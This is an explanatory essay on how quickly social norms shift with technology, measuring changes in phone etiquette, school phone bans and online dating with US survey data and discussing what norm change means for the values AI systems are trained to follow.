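# How fast technologies have changed social norms, and what that implies for aligning AI

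## What a social norm is and how its speed can be measured

Social norms are a group's informal rules of behaviour, such as queuing in order of arrival or lowering one's voice in a library. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems train them to respect such rules. A system's *alignment target* is the set of norms, values and preferences that the company wants it to respect, and this target changes when norms do. Phones, social media, online dating and satellite navigation each changed what people regard as normal or rude, and the use of AI is now changing it again. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems will have to follow norms as they shift. It also suggests that people can pick up norms from AI systems, as when a child asks a chatbot something too embarrassing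 to ask an adult. How much trouble this causes depends on how fast norms change, and estimates of that speed depend on what one counts as a norm and how one measures it.

### Two expectations

People use the word "norm" for habits, laws, fashions and moral convictions. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri proposed a stricter definition in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). In her definition, a rule for a type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. One is an *empirical expectation*: they believe that enough other people follow the rule. The other is a *normative expectation*: they believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it. Her variant of the second condition covers people who also need to believe that those others might punish a breach or reward compliance.

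The preference for following a social norm has to be conditional. We can therefore test whether a practice is a social norm by asking whether people would stop wanting to follow it if they learned that others had given it up, or that nobody expected it any more.

Suppose a group of friends keep their phones out of sight during shared meals. Each would like to read their own messages and to have the others' full attention, so their interests conflict, yet they all gain if everyone holds back. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for mixed situations like this. She calls driving on a particular side of the road a convention, since nobody gains by being the exception. The next question is why any one diner leaves their phone in a coat pocket.

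Leaving the phone in the coat might be a habit, like Bicchieri's example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. If the diner would leave it there even at a table where everyone else was texting, a social norm does not explain the behavior.

The diner might just have a private attitude that phones spoil meals. Such attitudes predict behaviour less well than one might suppose. Bicchieri describes a society in which bribery is widespread even though many people personally condemn it and the law forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur, which found that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them, and less on their own views.

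A law would be different again, because officials back it with formal penalties and, as Leibo and colleagues stress, a legal system has procedures for changing it on purpose. A city council could ban phones in restaurants starting on the first of next month. Nobody can repeal the friends' rule that way, because it changes only when enough of them change what they expect of one another.

*Adoption* is the share of a population that uses a technology. It is the easiest thing to mistake for a norm, because ownership figures are plentiful and easy to chart. But every diner can own a phone before people have settled whether phones may be used at dinner. Adoption still matters to the norm, because a rule about phones at dinner has nothing to apply to until people carry them.

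Bicchieri thinks that people often comply with a norm automatically, and become aware of the beliefs behind their compliance only when something contradicts those beliefs. She also distinguishes the people who *would* follow a rule if both expectations held from the people who follow it now because they believe that both do hold. A norm exists as long as the first group is large enough, even if almost no one is in the second. So a practice can lapse while the norm survives, and the practice can later return. People also differ in how many others they need to see complying before they join in, which is one reason a new norm may have a tipping point, a share of followers above which most of the remaining people soon follow it too.

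Theory does not settle how fast norms change. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb norms in childhood until the norms become part of their personality, which implies that norms change very slowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence goes against this view, since new norms can form quickly among strangers and old ones can end abruptly, as happened with smoking in public without asking permission. Leibo and colleagues give mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic as another example of rapid change, though they think inertia is more common. Bicchieri's account allows for both, because expectations that confirm one another can keep a rule in place for decades but can also disappear together.

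### Practice, approval and sanction

Pollsters can ask about three aspects of a norm: practice, approval and sanction. Practice is what people do, and what most people in a group do is the *descriptive norm*. Approval is what people think of the behavior, and what most people approve or disapprove of is the *injunctive norm*. Sanction is how people treat someone who breaks the rule.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes sanctions ranging from imprisonment to frowns and gossip. Sanctions can be studied with a questionnaire, as Mathew and Boyd did in 2014 with the Turkana, nomadic herders in northwest Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. They told people stories about a warrior who had failed to do his share of the fighting, then measured how often listeners endorsed criticising him, refusing to lend him an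 animal or refusing to let a daughter marry him. Listeners endorsed these penalties more often for a coward than for a warrior who merely lacked skill, which suggests that they were punishing the breach of a norm and not the poor result. The same method would work for norms about technology, such as not taking a phone call at a funeral.

Practice, approval and sanction can change at different speeds because they have different causes. Practice depends on temptation and convenience as well as on norms. If phones become more absorbing, more people will look at them during meals, but the same people may grow more annoyed when others do it. The practice would then become more common while approval of it fell.

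People can stop approving of a practice and still follow it. In one of Bicchieri's cases, women wear a veil that many of them dislike and do not believe anyone ought to wear. Each sees the others complying, takes this for religious conviction and complies as well. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Someone who measured the norm by counting veils would miss how little support it had left, which confidential interviews with the women would reveal.

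The order reverses for private behaviour. People may endorse a rule against premarital sex in public and break it in private, and if they take precautions, nobody sees the consequences. Bicchieri suspects that such norms outlast others because violations stay hidden, and that they may decay very quickly once people learn how widely they are broken.

Sanctions are the hardest of the three to interpret. If nobody scolds anyone for using a phone at the table, people may have abandoned the rule against it, or everyone may be obeying it. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom Turnbull described in 1972, had norms of sharing food and repaying favours, and went to great lengths to avoid them. They hunted alone and mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help. An observer looking for compliance or punishment would have seen little of either, although the norms were shaping daily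 life. The number of sanctions also depends on how easy they are to impose. Leibo and colleagues point out that a person on social media can join in condemning a stranger by pressing the share button, so reprimands can multiply while approval stays the same.

Asking respondents what they think *other people* approve of comes closer to Bicchieri's normative expectation than any of these questions. The answers can differ widely from what respondents themselves approve of. In interviews with Oregon landlords that Dawes reported in 1972, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The old rule against renting to such couples had already gone if measured by approval, but was at most halfway gone if measured by expectations.

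### Percentage points and odds

The simplest measure of speed is the *rate of norm change*, the change per year, in percentage points, in the share of people who hold a view or follow a practice, calculated from two comparable measurements. If 50% of adults accept something in one survey and 55% accept it five years later, the rate is (55 − 50) / 5, or one point per year. This rate is easy to understand, but it can be misleading near 0% or 100%. A view that 95% of people already hold can gain at most five more points, however quickly the remaining 5% change their minds.

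The alternative is to work with odds. The odds of a view are the share of people who hold it divided by the share who do not, or *p* / (1 − *p*). The measure of change is the factor by which the odds grew between the two surveys. Three invented examples, each a change of five percentage points, show the difference.

| Change in share | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
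| 5% to 10% | 0.053 | 0.111 | 2.11 |
| 50% to 55% | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 90% to 95% | 9.00 | 19.00 | 2.11 |

When a norm spreads from 50% to 55% of people, the holdouts fall from 50 in every hundred to 45, a loss of one in ten. When it spreads from 90% to 95%, they fall from ten to five, a loss of half. If each change took five years, the odds grew by about 4% a year in the first case and 16% a year in the second.

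Odds also give a better picture of how a norm changes over time. If a view starts at 10% support and its odds double every five years, it gains about 8 points in the first five years, 17 in the fourth five-year period and 10 in the sixth. The change seems to speed up and then slow down when measured in points, even though the odds grow at a constant rate.

However, odds magnify small errors when a share is close to 0 or 100%. Pollsters usually publish whole percentages, so a reported 90% could be anything from 89.5% to 90.5%. Because of rounding alone, the true multiplier for a move from 90% to 95% could be anywhere from 1.80 to 2.49, compared with 1.17 to 1.27 for a move from 50% to 55%. It is sensible to report both measures and to distrust the odds near the extremes. Neither measure can distinguish persuasion from cohort replacement, in which the average shifts because older people die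 and younger ones grow up.

### Comparing two surveys

All of this arithmetic assumes that the pollsters asked the same kind of people the same question in the same way, which they often did not.

Survey answers from different years are evidence of a changed norm only if the questions concern the same behavior in the same setting. "Is it acceptable to use a phone in a restaurant?" and "Is it acceptable to use a phone at a family dinner?" concern two different norms, so a gap between the answers is no evidence of change. Even when the wording stays the same, the behavior it describes can change. In 2000 "using a mobile phone" mostly meant talking aloud, but now it mostly means looking at a screen in silence, so repeating the old question would compare opinions about two different acts.

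If the group being surveyed changes, a survey can show a trend when no one's opinion has changed. This is especially likely with new technologies, because pollsters often survey their users. Suppose a quarter of adults own a device, and 80% of these owners think it's fine to use it at dinner, compared with 40% of everyone else. Years later every adult owns one, and nobody has changed their mind. Approval among owners has still fallen from 80% to 50%, because the owners now include the people who were less likely to approve from the start, and this fall could be mistaken for a backlash.

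Survey results also depend on whether people answer face to face, by telephone or on a web form. People tend to admit less to a live interviewer when they fear disapproval, so switching to a web form can suddenly raise the reported share of people who do something frowned upon. Even when the survey method stays the same, reported practice can rise faster than actual practice as a stigma fades, because people who had been doing the thing all along begin to say so. People do not always try to look virtuous, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that those who give blood or return a lost wallet often play down their generosity and say they had selfish motives.

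Finally, many published trends rest on only two dates. Two points always make a straight line, even if the whole change happened in one year or opinion rose and fell back in between. Surveys from 2018 and 2024, for example, could miss most of what happened to mask-wearing. Pollsters also tend to start asking about a behaviour only once people are arguing over it, so the early part of the change goes unrecorded. Sampling error also matters more with only two dates. If each survey reached 1,000 randomly chosen people, the margin of error on a move from 50% to 55% is about 4.4 points either way. If that move took five years, the estimated rate of one point per year could be anything from 0.1 to 1.9.

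### How an AI system takes in norms

A chatbot starts as a *language model*, a program that developers train to continue text written by people, and it learns much common sense about conduct from that text. Leibo and colleagues recall an old worry about cleaning robots, which should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put a stray phone aside for its owner. Researchers once expected to have to specify such rules by hand, but a language model can already make the distinction. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour more deliberately.

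One is human ratings, in which hired raters compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark the better ones. The developer uses these ratings to adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that it becomes more likely to give the kind of answer the raters preferred. Leibo and colleagues say that the raters' own norms need not pass into the model this way, since the developer chooses the raters and writes their instructions. It can have them apply rules that somebody else laid down, as a jury does.

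Companies also write down their principles. Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude uses the document to produce example conversations and rank possible answers, and the company can train later versions on the results. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of how the company's models currently behave. Both companies treat these texts as unfinished, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on 18 August 2026. A developer can also put a written rule, such as a ban on insulting users, at the start of every conversation without changing the model's weights.

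Remembering a particular user doesn't change the model's weights either. The product stores notes from earlier conversations, for instance that someone likes blunt criticism, and adds them to the text the model processes before answering. OpenAI accordingly lists memory as a feature of the product, not of the model. These notes record one person's preferences, which are not social norms on Bicchieri's definition. Leibo and colleagues argue that once someone's customised assistant has to deal with other people, the group's norms determine what is appropriate, whatever its owner has told it.

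## Phone manners in public, in company and at school

American pollsters have asked about phone manners since at least 2000, and their surveys show that people apply different rules in different settings. Since 2000, the rule for buses and trains has loosened considerably, the rule for cinemas has not changed, and support for strict rules in schools has grown.

### Loud calls in public

The research group Public Agenda asked 2,013 adults by telephone how often they came across people using mobile phones in a loud or annoying manner in public (Farkas, Johnson and colleagues, *Aggravating Circumstances*, 2002). Pollsters asked Americans nearly the same question for Ipsos' *Rudeness Study* (2005) and ABC News' *Poll* (2006). The Pew Research Center asked it in a March 2006 survey of 1,503 people (Rainie and Keeter, *Americans say their cell phones aid them during emergencies*, 2006), again for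 *The Best (and Worst) of Mobile Connectivity* (2012), and again in 2014 (Rainie and Zickuhr, *Americans' Views on Mobile Etiquette*, 2015).

| Interviews | Source | Answer counted | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2002 | Farkas and colleagues | "Often" | 49% |
| August 2005 | Ipsos | "Frequently" | 55% |
| January 2006 | ABC News | "Often" | 57% |
| March 2006 | Pew Research Center | "Frequently" | 50% |
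| March–April 2012 | Pew Research Center | "Frequently" | 39% |
| June 2014 | Rainie and Zickuhr | "Frequently" | 30% |

The share of people who often encountered loud phone calls rose by eight points between 2002 and January 2006, or two points a year. In Pew's surveys, it then fell by 11 points in six years, or 1.8 points a year. Joining the two trends into one curve would be a mistake, because ABC News and Pew got results seven points apart when they polled within about two months of each other in 2006. That gap is almost as large as the rise since 2002. The two polls offered different answer choices, and Pew did half of its interviews on mobile phones.

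The drop to 30% in 2014 is also doubtful, because Pew had moved from telephone interviews to web and postal questionnaires. Over the same two years, the share of people who encountered loud calls at least occasionally rose from 74% to 79%. The fall from 50% to 39% is therefore the most reliable change in the table.

Callers may have become more considerate, in which case they should have drawn fewer reprimands. The share of phone owners who had received criticism or dirty looks for using a phone in public fell from 8% to 6%, which Pew Research Center calls largely unchanged. Callers' own reports are not much help, because so few people admit to bad manners. In an Ipsos survey, only 8% of adults admitted to making a loud or annoying call in the last few months.

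Listeners do not seem to have grown more tolerant of such calls. ABC News described many people as inured to them in 2006, but in its own figures 45% of those who encountered them were bothered "a lot", up from 40% in 2002. Americans did not become easier to please in general, either. AP-NORC's *Rude Behavior in Everyday Life and on the Campaign Trail* (2016), a poll by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 74% thought people were ruder than 20 or 30 years earlier, compared with 69% in 2005.

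People may also have talked on their phones less. Salon's *Fewer people annoyed by cell phone yapping* (2013) pointed out that the fall in annoyance coincided with the spread of smartphones after the first iPhone in 2007. In 2006, only 35% of owners used text messages. By 2014, 61% had read a message at their most recent social gathering, while 33% had placed a call. A drop in talking looks like the most likely explanation, though none of these surveys measured how many calls people made.

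If it is right, the fall is not evidence about the norm. If everyone switched to texting, the share of people who encountered loud calls would drop to zero, even if everyone disliked such calls as much as before. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as "loud or annoying", so their answers depend on both the number of calls and their patience for them.

### The duty to answer

While people were complaining about calls, they were also starting to expect one another to take them. The University of Michigan's *Cell phone survey shows love-hate relationship* (2005), a telephone survey of 752 adults, found that only 30% of Americans in March 2005 agreed that people should be reachable at any time or place. Rainie and Keeter reported that a year later, 24% of mobile phone users often felt they had to answer even when a call interrupted a meeting or a meal, as did 31% of users under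 30.

By 2012, people also criticized phone owners who were hard to reach. Pew Research Center found that 39% of owners had heard complaints from people they knew about not replying promptly to calls or texts, and 33% about not checking their phone often enough. Only 12% had heard complaints that they spent too much time on it.

The three surveys used different questions, so they can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of change. They suggest that people in 2012 were already expected, to some extent, to be available, whatever they would have told a pollster about being reachable "any time or any place". That expectation also conflicts with the older rule about attending to the people in the room, so someone whose phone rings at dinner has to disappoint either the caller or the others at the table.

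### A separate rule for each setting

The survey Rainie and Zickuhr published in 2015 is the most detailed on where people think it is acceptable to use a phone. Pew surveyed 3,217 adults between 30 May and 30 June 2014, a year before the report came out.

| Setting | Generally OK | Generally not OK |
|---|---|---|
| Walking down the street | 77% | 23% |
| Public transport | 75% | 25% |
| Waiting in line | 74% | 26% |
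| Restaurant | 38% | 62% |
| Family dinner | 12% | 88% |
| Meeting | 5% | 94% |
| Cinema or other quiet place | 5% | 95% |
| Worship | 4% | 96% |

All age groups ranked the settings in roughly the same order by how acceptable phone use was, but the share who accepted it differed by age. On public transport, 90% of adults under 30 accepted phone use, compared with 54% of those aged 65 and over. In restaurants, the shares were 50% and 26%.

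We can estimate how fast these rules changed by comparing Pew's 2014 figures with an earlier, weaker source, the polls that the phone retailer LetsTalk commissioned. ClickZ's *Calling for Politeness* reports that in August 2002, 45% of Americans accepted talking on a phone on public transport and 28% in a restaurant, while 94% rejected it in a cinema. By 2014, approval had risen by about 2.5 points a year on public transport and 0.8 points a year in restaurants, but had not risen in cinemas.

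However, LetsTalk asked about *talking* on a phone and Pew about *using* one, which by 2014 could mean looking silently at a screen, so some of the apparent loosening probably comes from the different wording. That problem affects every setting, so the contrast between buses and cinemas is better evidence than any single rate. The contrast is still imperfect evidence, because silent use may be a bigger improvement over talking on a bus than in a dark cinema, where the screen still glows.

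Phone use in restaurants has the longest polling record. Approval was 31% in 2000, 28% in 2002 and 34% in 2006. Engadget's *Survey sez* (2006) reported the last figure, which came from a poll for Samsung. Pew found 38% approval in 2014, and AP-NORC found 35% in 2016, with 50% opposed and 15% choosing a middle answer that Pew had not offered. Phone ownership meanwhile rose from 66% of adults in 2004 to 92% in the 2014 survey. If owning a phone were enough to make people tolerate phones, approval should have risen by more than these few points.

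Family dinners are an even clearer case. Only 10% of smartphone owners accepted phone use there, compared with 19% of people with no mobile phone, although smartphone owners were more accepting in almost every other setting. Perhaps they knew better how much a phone takes attention away from the rest of the family. Britons seem to feel much the same. YouGov found no age group in which most people accepted taking a call, texting or checking social media at the dinner table.

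Some rules changed direction. According to ClickZ and to Hines (2006), in *Cell Phone Etiquette Matures, in Theory*, approval of phone calls in cars fell from 76% in 2000 to 46% in 2002, about 13 points a year, but was back at 63% by 2006. Many local bans on talking while driving came into force while approval was falling. Approval of calls in the bathroom rose from 39% in 2000 to 62% in 2003 before falling to 38% in 2006. These numbers are only rough evidence, because LetsTalk, which commissioned the surveys, sold hands-free kits and used different polling firms in 2002 and 2006. Still, a straight line through the first two surveys about cars would have predicted that approval would reach zero around 2006.

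### Phones among friends

The 2014 survey seems to show hypocrisy about phone use at social gatherings. Among all adults, 82% thought it hurts the conversation or atmosphere at least occasionally, yet 89% of phone owners had used their phone at the last gathering they attended. Since 92% of adults owned a phone, about 82% of all adults had used one at their last gathering. At least 64% must therefore have both held this opinion and used a phone.

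But the two questions were about different things. Rainie and Zickuhr counted any of eight activities as use, including taking a photo and receiving a call. Of the people who had used a phone, 78% gave at least one reason connected with the group, such as sharing a picture of the gathering or looking up something of interest to the others. Only 30% gave a reason for withdrawing from the group, such as having lost interest. The figure for harm also includes people who thought that phones hurt a gathering only occasionally; 37% thought they did so *frequently*.

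The norm may therefore be narrower than "no phones in company". People may object to someone who withdraws from the group to use a phone, but not to someone who photographs the cake. Most phone owners (75%) also thought their own use took little or none of their attention from the group. They may be right, or they may be judging themselves by their intentions and other people by how their phone use looks.

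There is also weak evidence of the conditional preference that Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires. Among phone users, 90% of those who had used a phone at their last gathering remembered someone else doing so, compared with 68% of those who had not. People may take out a phone because others have. It is equally possible that heavy users tend to have friends who are also heavy users, and a survey about a single gathering cannot distinguish between these explanations.

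The gap between approval and practice was still there a decade later. In July 2025, YouGov's *Screen Time* (2025) found that 36% of American adults thought it acceptable to look at a smartphone while spending time with a friend, and 49% thought it unacceptable. Two months earlier, in YouGov's *Phone Use* (2025), 63% said they typically check their phone at least once when with a friend.

Pew asked about public manners again in November 2024, when it surveyed 9,609 adults, mostly online, about eight behaviours. Respondents rated each one as always, usually, sometimes, rarely or never acceptable (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 159 Final Topline*, 2024). Two of the eight were about sound. 59% said playing music out loud was rarely or never acceptable, and 57% said the same about wearing headphones or earbuds while talking to someone in person, such as a shopkeeper. Photographing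 strangers without permission drew more disapproval than either.

These are old rules applied to new devices: not imposing your noise on strangers, and paying attention to the person speaking to you. Pew had no earlier round for comparison, so the figures show that majorities still hold the rules but not whether support has fallen. The age gap suggests that support for the rule about earbuds may weaken. Pew Research Center's *Almost half of Americans say people have gotten ruder since the COVID-19 pandemic* puts disapproval of breaking it at 76% among people aged 65 and over and 36% among those under 30. The midpoints of those two age groups are about fifty years apart. If every generation kept its present view for life, cohort replacement alone would lower average disapproval by roughly 0.8 percentage points a year. If people grow stricter as they age, disapproval would fall more slowly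 or not at all.

### The turn against phones in school

In the 2002 LetsTalk poll, 90% of respondents thought it unacceptable to talk on a phone on school property. Pupils brought phones to school anyway, and most high-school teachers came to see them as a major distraction in class. In 2023 Florida became the first state to pass a law on phones in schools. Since then the country has moved towards stricter rules, while nearly everyone owns a phone.

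Pew Research Center has asked adults three times whether they would support a cellphone ban for middle and high school students. It reported the results in *Most Americans back cellphone bans during class, but fewer support all-day restrictions* (2024), *Americans' support for school cellphone bans has ticked up since last year* (2025) and *More Americans now support than oppose all-day school cellphone bans* (2026). The interviews took place in early October 2024, mid-June 2025 and late May 2026, so the rates below use intervals of 0.69 and 0.96 years.

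| Support for a ban | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Points per year, 2024–25 | Points per year, 2025–26 | Points per year, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In class, all adults | 68% | 74% | 77% | 8.7 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| All day, all adults | 36% | 44% | 48% | 11.6 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| In class, under 30 | 45% | 57% | 57% | 17.4 | 0 | 7.3 |

These rates are high compared with the loud-call figures, which changed by two points a year or less, but they come from only a few surveys over a short period. Support for the all-day ban rose by more points than support for the class ban, but it also had more room to grow. The odds of support grew almost equally fast, by about 35% and 32% a year. The jump among adults under 30 is somewhat doubtful because it is based on a small part of each sample and happened entirely between two surveys.

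People must have changed their minds about bans, because twenty months is too short for cohort replacement to explain any of the rise in support. Replacement would also have lowered support, since young adults favour bans least. Support rose in every age group, though only 28% of adults under 30 backed an all-day ban in 2026, up from 18% in 2024.

Supporting a ban isn't quite the same as disapproving of phones in class, either. Of the adults who opposed a class ban in 2024, 37% said a major reason was that it would be hard to enforce, and 32% said that parents should decide. The most common major reason was that parents should be able to reach their child when needed, given by 60% of all opponents and 70% of those with a child at school. Here the expectation that people answer their phones conflicts with the expectation that they pay attention to the teacher, as it does with guests at dinner.

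Teenagers support school phone bans less than adults do. Pew Research Center's *About 4 in 10 teens support cellphone bans in classrooms* (2026) reports a survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. For a ban during class, 41% were in favour and 51% opposed. For an all-day ban, 17% were in favour and 73% opposed. A few months earlier, 74% of adults had supported a class ban and 44% had supported an all-day ban.

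Pupils' behaviour may be changing without their approval. Chalkbeat's *Students are more likely to support this type of school cellphone ban* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey in which 48% of teenagers said their school lets them bring a phone but not take it out during the day. These teenagers estimated that they used devices for 1.3 hours of the school day, compared with 1.6 hours among those whose schools ban phones only in class. The 18-minute difference is based on pupils' own guesses, and the schools may have differed in other ways.

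A National Bureau of Economic Research study, summarised by K-12 Dive, looked at schools that lock phones in pouches. In the first year, suspensions rose and students' well-being fell, but both effects later disappeared. Pupils may have tested the rule at first and then got used to it, though suspensions would also fall if teachers gave up enforcing it.

### Did the law lead opinion?

Most states seem to have followed public opinion on banning phones in class. Support was already 68% in October 2024. Nearly seven months later, KFF's *A Look at State Efforts to Ban Cellphones in Schools* (2025) counted only eleven states with a statewide ban or restriction. Florida's law came before Pew's first survey, so these figures don't show what opinion was when the movement began.

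The number of states depends heavily on which policies one counts. Three weeks after the date of KFF's count, Amy's *25 American states have laws that ban or regulate cellphones in schools* (2025) gave more than twice KFF's number. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Cellphone Policies in K-12 Schools* (2026) counted 31 states that had acted by the start of the 2025–26 school year, including those that only recommend a policy or offer incentives for one. By March 2026, Ballotpedia's *Kansas becomes thirty-third state to enact a K-12 cellphone ban* (2026) listed 33 states with bans and 41 with some law on the subject.

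On all-day bans, however, legislators moved ahead of national opinion, although opinion in the states that acted may have been more favourable. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February 2026 that 19 states and the District of Columbia required students to put their phones away for the whole day. Pew's latest survey at the time had found 44% in favour and 46% against. Its May 2026 survey was the first in which supporters outnumbered opponents, and at 48% they were still not a majority.

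It is harder to say whether the laws then changed people's minds. Support grew fastest between October 2024 and June 2025, before many of the new rules took effect, and more slowly during the school year when they did. That counts against the idea that adults were persuaded by seeing the bans in practice. The debate around the laws could have persuaded them earlier, or worry about teenagers' mental health could have moved both voters and legislators. Pew's national averages can't separate these explanations, but comparing opinion in states that banned phones early and states that waited would help.

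## Online dating and the fading of its stigma

We can compare how quickly people took up online dating with how quickly they came to approve of it, because sociologists have recorded how couples met while pollsters asked what people thought of meeting online. Surveys of phone manners rarely tracked behaviour and opinion together for long.

People once looked down on anyone who had to advertise for a partner. The Atlantic's *The 5 Years That Changed Dating* quotes the editor of a New York Times wedding column, who recalled that some couples in the 1990s said, "often sheepishly", that they had met through personal advertisements. Dating websites appeared in the mid-1990s, and people were suspicious of them too.

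### How couples met

The best evidence on what people actually do comes from the How Couples Meet and Stay Together surveys, which the Stanford sociologist Michael Rosenfeld leads. *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) combined a 2009 survey with a 2017 survey of new respondents. Both surveys asked people to write the story of how and where they first met their partner, and in what year, and prompted those who wrote too little to add more.

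The researchers then coded about 5,500 stories from people with different-sex partners. A story could have several codes, so a couple whose mutual friend had forwarded a dating profile counted under both "online" and "friends". To check consistency, the 2017 coder recoded 569 of the 2009 stories. The two sets of codes agreed almost perfectly on which couples had met online.

The surveys reach back to 1940 because respondents recalled the year they met their partner. People tend to leave friends out of older stories, which would make the friends' share look too small in the past. Introductions by friends therefore probably declined more steeply than the surveys show. The 2009 data also leave out couples who had separated, though Rosenfeld and colleagues found that how couples met did not affect whether they broke up. Stigma may have led some people not to mention a website, although typing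 their answers instead of talking to an interviewer may have made them more candid.

Almost none of the heterosexual couples who met before 1995 met online. The share reached about 22% by 2005, stayed there until 2009, and then rose to 39% for couples who met in 2017. The share who met through friends fell from 33% in 1995 to 20% in 2017, and meeting online overtook it around 2013. Couples who met online and then went to a bar or restaurant for their first date account for all of the apparent rise in meeting at those places.

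The online share therefore grew by about two points a year until 2005, stayed flat for four years, and then grew by about two points a year again. A forecaster in 2009 could reasonably have concluded that the share had peaked. Smartphones then made dating sites portable, and phone apps accounted for at least half of the growth between 2010 and 2017.

Same-sex couples shifted to meeting online much earlier. About 65% of those who met in 2017 met online, but the share was already close to that in the 2009 survey. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the early lead to the size of the pool, because a website with millions of members is most useful to people whose potential partners are hard to find among friends and neighbours.

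Friends also became less involved in online meetings. Among couples who met online, the share brought together by third parties fell from 11.2% in the 2009 survey to 3.7% in the 2017 survey. These are about 20 of 179 couples and 12 of 323, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The share who had been complete strangers rose from 81% to 89.5%.

The 2017 respondents took the survey again in autumn 2020 and spring 2022, and Rosenfeld has added the results to the graph on his website. Cato Institute's *What If Smartphones Aren't Killing Romance — but Saving It?* uses that graph to report that more than 50% of couples who met in 2021 met online. But the two waves added only 117 and 74 different-sex couples, and for a share near 50%, a sample of 74 has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

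The pandemic also distorted those years. *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession* (Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that 53% of single adults in 2020 found it harder to meet new people face to face. Relationships less than a year old fell from 5.5% of all relationships in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022. The online share could have risen only because fewer couples were meeting in person. The last firm figure is the 39% for 2017. Dazed gives an estimate of 61% for 2024, but the project's data page, *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017 (HCMST 2017)* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023), lists no survey after spring 2022.

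Meeting "online" also includes more than dating apps. According to Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows*, an article from the Christian group Focus on the Family, Rosenfeld told The Atlantic that 25% to 30% of couples meet on dating apps, and that this share has been fairly steady since 2017. The other couples who met online did so through social media and other forums.

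This helps explain why Pew's numbers are lower. *5 facts about online dating* (Smith and Anderson, 2016) reports that 88% of people who had been with their partner for five years or less had met without a dating site. Pew Research Center (2023) found that one in ten of all partnered adults in 2022 had met their partner on a dating site or app. That figure includes marriages that began decades before the web, so it would rise slowly even if every new couple met online.

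### What people thought of online daters

Pew first asked about attitudes to online dating in autumn 2005. In *Online Dating*, Madden and Lenhart (2006) found that 44% of internet users agreed it was a good way to meet people and 44% disagreed. Pew repeated the questions by telephone in 2013, for its *Online Dating & Relationships*, and again in 2015. Smith (2016) published the 2015 results for internet users and for all adults in *15% of American adults have used online dating sites*.

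| Share who agree | Internet users, 2005 | Internet users, 2013 | Internet users, 2015 | All adults, 2013 | All adults, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online dating is a good way to meet people | 44% | 59% | 62% | 56% | 59% |
| It helps people find a better match | 47% | 53% | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| People who use dating sites are desperate | 29% | 21% | 19% | 23% | 23% |

Among internet users, approval of online dating kept rising after 2013 and the stigma kept falling. Pew's main figures were 44%, 59% and 59% for "a good way to meet people", and 29%, 21% and 23% for "desperate". Approval appears to stall and the stigma appears to rise slightly because the first two figures in each series describe internet users and the last describes all adults. The table implies that only about 40% of people who did not use the internet thought online dating was a good way to meet people, so including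 them lowered the average.

Approval of online dating among internet users rose by 18 points in just under ten years, or 1.9 points a year. Disapproval fell by only 12 points, because the share of people with no opinion also fell. Less than a fifth of the adult population is replaced in ten years, so cohort replacement could have produced this rise only if nearly everyone who entered the population approved and nearly everyone who left it disapproved. Most of the change must have come from people who changed their minds or formed an opinion.

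Most of the people who changed their minds had never dated online. Among those who had used dating sites, 79% called them a good way to meet people in both 2005 and 2013, and 80% did in 2015. The share of internet users who had tried a dating site was also the same in 2005 and 2013, at 11%. For overall approval to rise from 44% to 59%, approval among internet users who had never tried online dating must have risen from about 40% to about 57%.

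So approval rose for eight years while the share of people who had tried online dating stayed flat. The share of new couples meeting online was also flat for the first half of that period. Use grew only afterwards, from 11% of all adults in 2013 to 15% in 2015 and 30% in 2019. This order counts against the idea that people come to accept whatever has already become common. Fading stigma may have helped use to grow, but the dating app Tinder launched in 2012, and cheap, convenient apps could have produced the same growth even if attitudes had not changed.

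Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that people who had never tried online dating changed their minds about it because they came to know couples who had met online. Between 2005 and 2013, the share of adults who knew someone in a long-term relationship that began online rose from 15% to 29%. Madden and Lenhart quote a newspaper reader who was about to marry a man she had met on Nerve.com. She had joined because a friend recommended it, and the friend had joined because a mutual acquaintance had met his fiancée there.

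Stories like hers fit Bicchieri's account of norms. The statistics are harder to interpret, because fading stigma would also make couples more willing to say how they met. The share of adults who knew someone who had used a dating site rose from 31% to 42% while use barely changed, so part of the rise may have come from people becoming more open about it. Knowing someone who had used a dating site could then be a result of approval as well as a cause.

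### Acceptance without trust

Use stopped growing after 2019. *The Virtues and Downsides of Online Dating* (Anderson, Vogels and Turner, 2020) found that 30% of adults had used a dating site or app, and Pew Research Center (2023) found 30% again in July 2022. The doubling since 2015 is less certain than the plateau, because Pew had switched from telephone interviews to online questionnaires and changed the wording. SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026* (2026) also shows a flat trend, with 37% in 2024, 39% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. These figures are higher than Pew's, but SSRS is a different polling firm, so the gap doesn't show that use has grown since 2022.

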